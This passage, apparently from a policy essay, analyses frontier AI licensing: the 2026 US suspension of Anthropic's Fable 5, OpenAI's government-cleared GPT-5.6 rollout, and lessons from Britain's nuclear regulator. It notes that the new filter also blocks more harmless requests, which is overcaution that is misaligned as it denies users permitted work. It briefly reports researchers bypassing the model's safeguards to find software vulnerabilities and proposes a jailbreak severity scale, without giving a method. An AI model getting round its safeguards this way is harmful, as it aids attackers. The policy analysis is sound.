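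According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence. The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) compares this with the account of David Sacks, a former White House official, who said that the flaw was serious and that Anthropic had refused the administration's earlier request to fix it or withdraw the model. If Sacks is right, the company did get a warning, though perhaps not the evidence behind it.

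On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what standards the department had applied, whether it had judged other models the same way, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to remedy the problem, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said the decision had not needed the review by other departments that an ordinary license application gets (S&P Global, 2026).

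OpenAI's case was less formal. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to approved organizations, around 20 of them according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the strongest path to a wider release. Because the company had agreed to a request, it had no order to challenge in court. Kessler later told the committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

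Both restrictions ended quickly. Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 from June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after the government cleared it. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first clearance of an American frontier model through a government access process.

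Several commentators described the episode as licensing without standards. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" and urged Congress to set standards and a process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supported government oversight of dangerous models but called this version arbitrary and after the fact. Dean Ball, who together with Ramakrishnan had argued for regulating companies, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI and so had an interest in the matter, predicted that officials would keep refusing until they had a standard. Instead, they approved both companies' models within weeks, while Kessler was still saying that he expected the government to develop more rules, and approvals made without a standard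 can be as arbitrary as refusals.

In June the government had a technical concern and was judging models rather than companies' safety cultures. Complaints about notice, favoritism and appeal still arose, so a regulator doesn't avoid them by judging only products. Anthropic was already in litigation with the administration over a separate dispute, which made the favoritism complaint hard to dismiss even though the safety concern may have been sincere.

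The terms for lifting the controls also partly concerned how Anthropic runs itself. According to DW, the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to restore the restrictions if the company broke these commitments. "Proactively" and "cooperate" are about as vague as "good culture", and they appear in a private letter rather than a published rule.

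### Precision and evasion

To address the technical side of the dispute, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes a common scale for the severity of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The scale would score how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. Officials who disagreed about a score could still know what they were disagreeing about. A regulator could try something similar for organizations, but companies can try to work around any definite measure.

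Schuett and colleagues advise starting mainly with principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, rather than with rules, such as a requirement to run a specified test for dangerous capabilities. They argue that rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. The right balance can differ from one requirement to the next.

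A company's managers might give poor ratings to testers who delay a launch. A principle that staff must be free to raise safety concerns covers this, but the managers may honestly believe they are punishing slowness. A rule that nobody responsible for a launch date may rate the testers is much clearer, and an inspector can check it in an afternoon. But a launch manager can still get around it by complaining about a tester to whoever writes the ratings. If the regulator bans such complaints, it will also stop managers from reporting testers who really are careless.

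The regulator could combine a binding principle with a few published practices that count as compliance unless it has warned the company otherwise. Companies could adopt these practices for certainty or justify their own. If the regulator found that companies were evading a practice, it could withdraw it for the future without punishing anyone who had relied on it, which would avoid the problem in *Fox*. It would then use the principle alone to punish only conduct that no company could reasonably think acceptable, such as firing a tester for reporting a fault.

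Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and say that more rules might be better if they cannot. The assumption is reasonable when large companies are unsure how to comply, since they can hire lawyers and ask the regulator. Uncertainty about whether they may sell their main product at all is harder to handle. Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so even a brief, mistaken refusal of a license can be expensive.

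### Testing the safeguards

Published guidance is the easiest safeguard to provide. ONR publishes detailed guidance for applicants, but it must still be "satisfied" that their organizational capability and arrangements are adequate, so the guidance narrows ONR's judgment without removing it. American agencies can usually change guidance more easily than rules, and a new administration may read the same statute differently after a company has relied on the earlier guidance. The most important expectations should therefore be in formal rules.

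Writing duties as requirements for adequate arrangements, as the British conditions and the draft AI conditions do, helps more. An inspector can then check whether the company had a procedure for handling objections and followed it, and both sides can look at the same records. "Adequate" is still vague, and the inspector would still need evidence of how the procedure works in practice. But the inspector could base a finding on dates and decisions instead of impressions.

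The Lakewood mayor's duty to give reasons shows that written reasons are of limited use without a standard. The reasons also need to state specific facts. An applicant cannot answer the charge that it "has a weak safety culture", but it could answer a finding that three named launches went ahead with four qualified testers when its approved list required ten, or that it took five months to reply to an objection its own rules said it must answer in two weeks. If officials had to write reasons of this kind for every refusal, and publish as much of them as security allowed, it would be easier to compare how they treated rival companies.

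Giving reasons for a decision can expose the people who supplied the evidence. Testers who told an assessor in private that they were afraid of a manager may lose their jobs if the company can work out who they were. But a company can't properly contest an accusation from people it can't identify. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an engineer had lost his security clearance, and therefore his job, largely because of statements from people he never got to question. The Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized such a procedure. An AI law could have an independent judge see the full interviews while the company received a summary. It could also forbid refusing a license based only on anonymous statements, though some true complaints would then fail because no record supported them.

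A time limit needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. If the company may then go ahead, an understaffed agency will let dangerous training runs start by accident. If the company must keep waiting, officials can refuse it simply by doing nothing. *Freedman* suggests a middle course, even for a license unrelated to speech. The regulator could block a step for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, and would then have to persuade a judge to extend the block. Under a 14-day rule, Commerce would have had to produce its evidence against Fable 5 by June 26. Two weeks is very short for a dispute about culture, which may depend on months of observation, so the limit suits emergency orders better than decisions on a first license.

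An independent appeal is the strongest protection against a hostile official, provided that the tribunal can reconsider the facts and includes people who understand AI development. The tribunal could check whether the facts cited in the refusal were true, whether they showed a breach of a published duty, and whether the regulator had treated similar companies alike. It needn't reassess the company's whole culture, which it would probably do no better than the first assessors. The law would also have to specify whether the regulator's decision applies during the appeal. British employers who appeal against an improvement notice don't have to comply until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice, which stops dangerous work, normally stays in force. An AI law could likewise suspend orders to fix slower problems during an appeal and keep orders that address immediate danger in force.

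Appeals may still come too late. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, less time than many appeals take to reach a first hearing. A company that wants its next model approved may also choose not to sue the officials who will review it. OpenAI's response in June suggests that even a company that objects to the process may prefer to cooperate.

The regulator could also use judgments about culture only to decide how closely to watch a company, and refuse or withdraw a license only for breaches of clearly defined duties. ONR's attention levels work roughly this way, and the NRC likewise addressed culture in a policy statement rather than an enforceable rule. Even a fairly accurate culture review would flag many sound companies, but under this approach a company flagged by mistake would face extra visits rather than lose its license.

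Closer scrutiny can also be a punishment. Inspectors take up managers' time, the company may have to pay for them, and a published warning can frighten customers. A hostile official who can't refuse a license might order repeated inspections instead, which are harder to challenge in court. The regulator could limit this by publishing its reasons for raising a company's level of scrutiny, reviewing that level every six months, and letting the company appeal to someone outside the inspection team.

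The drawback of this approach is that a recklessly led company can keep its license as long as it breaches no definite duty. Inspectors who noticed the recklessness could watch the company more closely, and the regulator could write a new duty, but it would have to let the company keep operating until that duty took effect or the danger became immediate enough for an emergency order.

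## Whether a regulator could do this without capture or paperwork

An inspector who checks staffing at an AI developer has to understand how people test frontier models to judge whether ten testers are enough. The inspector also needs training in interviews, and without it may not notice that the testers are afraid. Few people have both skills. Even a regulator that found them could grow too close to the handful of companies it licensed, or demand so many documents that safety staff spent their time writing instead of testing.

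### Finding the people and paying them

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that an American agency could easily run an AI licensing system. The agency would have to write criteria, review applications, watch for breaches and revoke licenses. They question whether the government can hire, train and keep enough technical staff to do this. They also expect standards to be hard to set, because nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer trains it. Someone would have to decide which updates need a new license, and as small models improved, the number of applications could overwhelm the agency.

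The number of models and their updates are mainly problems for a license that covers individual models. They matter less if the license covers companies, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, but licensing companies doesn't increase the supply of qualified inspectors.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, in which a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can proceed. This works for drugs because a molecule is easy to identify, scientists know how to measure harms such as liver damage, and a company can hardly run clinical trials in secret. The paper finds that frontier AI fits these conditions poorly so far, though it might fit them better later.

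A company is easier to identify than a model, and licensing the company may also make it easier to observe. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulated firms often have to set up compliance departments, which produce data and deal with the regulator. American bank regulators receive hundreds of indicators from each bank every quarter. An AI regulator could similarly ask for figures on vacancies, overdue tests and unanswered objections, but nobody yet knows how strongly such figures predict a dangerous model.

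Carpenter and Ezell also cite a study of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. This is a worrying precedent for a developer license, because most of the license's conditions would apply after the company received it.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives some idea of the staff required. In 2025/26 it had an average of 658 full-time-equivalent staff, including administrators, and spent £105.7 million, of which the nuclear industry paid £98.5 million through charges. According to ONR's *Deputy Chief Nuclear Inspector Candidate Brief* (2026), the regulator oversees 36 licensed sites, and its specialist inspectors cover engineering, cybersecurity and human factors (how people's abilities and working conditions affect what they do).

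Government AI institutes are smaller and do different work. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's website listed more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute that later became CAISI. Both institutes mainly study and test models, and neither can refuse a license.

ONR has about 18 staff for each licensed site. At that ratio, a regulator with ten AI developers would need about 180 people, who would cost roughly £29 million a year at ONR's average cost per employee. If it paid three times ONR's salaries to compete with AI companies, the total would be about £71 million. That is around 1 percent of the companies' combined spending, even if each spent only $1 billion a year. The estimate is crude, because ONR also regulates transport and security, and a developer may need more or less inspection than a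 nuclear site. But it suggests that money is a smaller obstacle than finding the people, since even METR has only about 35 employees.

Relying on fees can also limit a regulator's research and training. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the final report of Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, explains that ONR can charge companies for research and staff training only if these relate directly to technologies or activities it already regulates. An AI regulator under the same rule would struggle to study a new kind of system before a developer had built one, so it would need some public money as well.

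A regulator can also have the weaknesses it looks for in others. ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) lists the risks that ONR lacks the right skills, leadership or flexibility, and that its culture doesn't consistently promote accountability and learning. ONR postponed its 2025/26 staff survey by a year to give staff time to notice the changes it had made after the previous one. That is a reasonable explanation, but an inspector would probably be skeptical if a license holder offered it. ONR plans to assess its own culture this year, and an AI regulator ought to do the same and publish the results.

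The agency could build expertise before it had the power to refuse a license. *Certified Safe* favors approval regulation for frontier AI but calls for serious government preparation first. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, which would teach officials about the risks without a drastic increase in staff. Inspectors could spend a year or two reading incident reports and accompanying auditors, and some could come from nuclear power, aviation or medicine, where people already study how organizations handle danger. They would still need AI researchers to help them judge whether a company's staffing list made sense.

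### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. People have suspected capture in AI licensing from the start, partly because AI companies themselves asked for a licensing system. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Sam Altman urged Congress to create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

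Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, called the lobbying for licenses a form of capture. They warned that if it succeeded, AI companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They also argued that malicious developers would ignore the law. Governments could monitor data centers for large training runs, but this would take increasingly intrusive surveillance as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Licensing would therefore delay such developers by a few years at most. It would also leave a handful of companies in control of the best models. A security flaw in one model could then affect thousands of applications, and those companies would have great influence over what people can discuss with AI.

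These arguments partly conflict, since a license that nobody can enforce won't keep many competitors out. Both could be partly right if honest start-ups obeyed the law and reckless ones didn't. But Kapoor and Narayanan were arguing against a plan to limit who could build powerful models. A rule on how the largest developers treat their testers would limit this far less. It would do nothing about a criminal group, but it would be easier to enforce because a company with thousands of employees can't easily hide.

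David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the charge again in 2026, calling Amodei's November plan for AI legislation "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A rule could be good even if the company asking for it expects to benefit. One useful test is whether the rule would also burden its supporters. Amodei's plan would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals, although a company in the lead may have less to lose from a slower race. The plan doesn't ask for a license that would let officials judge Anthropic's own leadership, so the charge of self-interest applies less to organizational criteria than to the rest of the debate.

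Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation and thinks Amodei is sincere, but objects to company leaders designing their own oversight. Karpf argues that Amodei is asking the government to require what Anthropic already does. Karpf shares Gyges's doubts about embedded evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily. Karpf has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that pay to end up applying for one.

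A legal right of access wouldn't close that pay gap. Median pay and benefits at ONR were £87,184 in 2025/26, less than a third of that $400,000.

Organizational criteria are especially likely to let companies design their own oversight. Hardly anyone outside the leading developers knows how to run one, so a regulator that asked what good management looks like would hear those developers describe their own practices. It might then require a safety framework, a safety committee and a chief safety officer, and mark down a newcomer that handled the same dangers differently. Goal-setting rules help because they let a company justify a different method. The regulator could also involve former employees, academics and safety specialists from other industries in the drafting, and publish the changes each company requested.

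Inspecting a company's culture takes months of conversations, during which an inspector may come to like the managers and see problems as they do. Rotating inspectors between companies every two or three years would reduce this risk, but each move would lose some of the inspector's useful knowledge of the company. Barring inspectors from joining a licensed company for a year or two after they leave the regulator would also help, though it would make the job harder to fill.

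Confining licenses to a few large developers is a fairly good answer to the complaint about start-ups, since a small company would face no application or fees until it approached the threshold. But the threshold has to measure the right thing. Guha and colleagues criticize a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have licensed only platforms with many users and high sales, noting that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. Spending is a better measure because a developer usually has to spend heavily before it has customers, but a spending threshold would miss a cheap breakthrough.

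A small number of license holders makes capture easier. If ten companies paid equal fees, each would provide a tenth of the regulator's income, and losing one could eliminate 18 of the regulator's 180 jobs. Inspectors who wanted better-paid work would also have only ten obvious employers to choose from. Congress could set the agency's budget separately from the fees it collected, so that a closure or a refused license wouldn't reduce its funding. Congress could also give licensing decisions to a separate panel, so that the inspectors who knew the managers best would give evidence but not decide.

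### When documents take the place of safety work

A company can satisfy an honest, competent inspector without becoming any safer. *Safety clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) defines clutter as procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. Clutter can duplicate other safety work, apply a rule made for one job to jobs where it makes no sense, or specify far more detail than the task needs. It builds up because adding a form after an incident is easy, while anyone who removes one may be blamed for the next accident. Workers learn that much of the paperwork is pointless and may stop taking the useful parts seriously. The paper explains how clutter arises but doesn't show how many accidents it causes.

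The draft conditions for AI developers could easily produce clutter. They require a staffing list, a register of changes, written justifications, committee minutes and an incident register. If keeping these up to date took each of the company's four testers one day a week, the team would lose four working days a week when it was already six people short. Managers could also start treating a completed justification as proof that a staff cut was safe, and stop asking the people who would have to work with the smaller team.

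AI may make this worse, because a developer's agents could draft a long and persuasive justification in minutes. Its length and polish would no longer show that anyone had thought it through. ONR gave all its staff an AI assistant in 2025/26, and an AI regulator would probably do the same. In the worst case, one system would write the justification, another would summarize it for the inspector, and no person would have considered whether the cut was wise.

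An inspector can check for needless paperwork by asking which decisions a document changed. If nobody can name one, the company should simplify the document or drop it. The regulator could apply the same test to its own requirements every two years and cancel those that failed. It would have to be careful with requirements for rare emergencies, because a good evacuation plan may go unused for decades.

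### Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

Fingleton's taskforce reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. Fingleton accepted that regulation wasn't the only cause but considered it central. A single defense project could face up to six regulators, with none in charge. Regulators often made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk, and the law put process ahead of results. Government departments were slow to decide, and companies with little competition had weak incentives to challenge excessive demands. Fingleton found complacency and extreme risk aversion across the sector.

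He attributes the caution to a system that punishes failure but can't reward success, so people protect themselves with complex procedures. The same would apply to an AI regulator. An official would face an inquiry for licensing an AI developer shortly before a disaster, but would probably hear only complaints after asking a sound company for another 200 pages.

The taskforce proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would make the final decision on all major regulatory questions. It would first hear regulators, companies and others, in public as far as national security allowed. Until the commission existed, one regulator, normally ONR, would lead on each matter. The government, not the regulators, would define how much risk is tolerable. Safety cases would again be documents for companies to use, instead of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

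That is a serious criticism of a system that many people, including some who write about AI, treat as a model. If experienced nuclear companies write safety cases mainly to satisfy inspectors, AI developers could do the same with a staffing baseline. But the taskforce's main complaints are about overlapping regulators, planning law, environmental rules and excessive caution about technical risks. Its list of primary problems doesn't include the duty to keep enough competent people or to take independent advice. The taskforce also had a remit to speed up delivery and took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. It did not directly cite the responses it received, partly so that people could speak openly, so outsiders can't easily check how common the worst examples are.

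The regime's safety record is the main evidence on the other side. Fingleton called the record excellent and the regulators expert and independent, and reported that most of the organizations consulted emphasized how much people trust them. ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry reports regulator* (2025) records a small fall in reportable injuries and dangerous occurrences in 2024/25, after variable and declining performance in 2023, though some sites needed more attention. We can't tell from a good record which parts of the system produced it. The paperwork may have prevented accidents, or good engineers may have prevented them despite it. Cutting the paperwork would be one way to find out, but because severe accidents are rare, that could take decades.

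39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) reports that the government committed in March to carrying out all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations. That month ONR held the first meeting under the lead regulator model. It also brought together senior figures from the operating companies, who firmly committed to simplifying the structure of their safety cases. It has begun updating its licensing guidance and is revising its Safety Assessment Principles. In its corporate plan, it promises to be "less risk averse and more open to innovation" while keeping its decisions independent.

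39 Essex Chambers judged that none of the changes ONR had made by August amounted to a "radical reset" of site licensing. The Commission needs legislation, and it was still unclear how much of ONR's licensing role it would take over. The lawyers expect that some risks which would now stop a license application may become acceptable, but they warn against losing caution entirely.

ONR (2026) also announced that its sponsorship would move on August 1 from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The energy department now oversees ONR's governance and also pursues the government's plans for more nuclear power. ONR says that no policy functions will change, and a sponsor doesn't decide individual licenses. But ONR lists a perceived loss of independence among its strategic risks, and an AI regulator would face a similar risk if it answered to a department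 whose main task was helping the country's AI companies grow.
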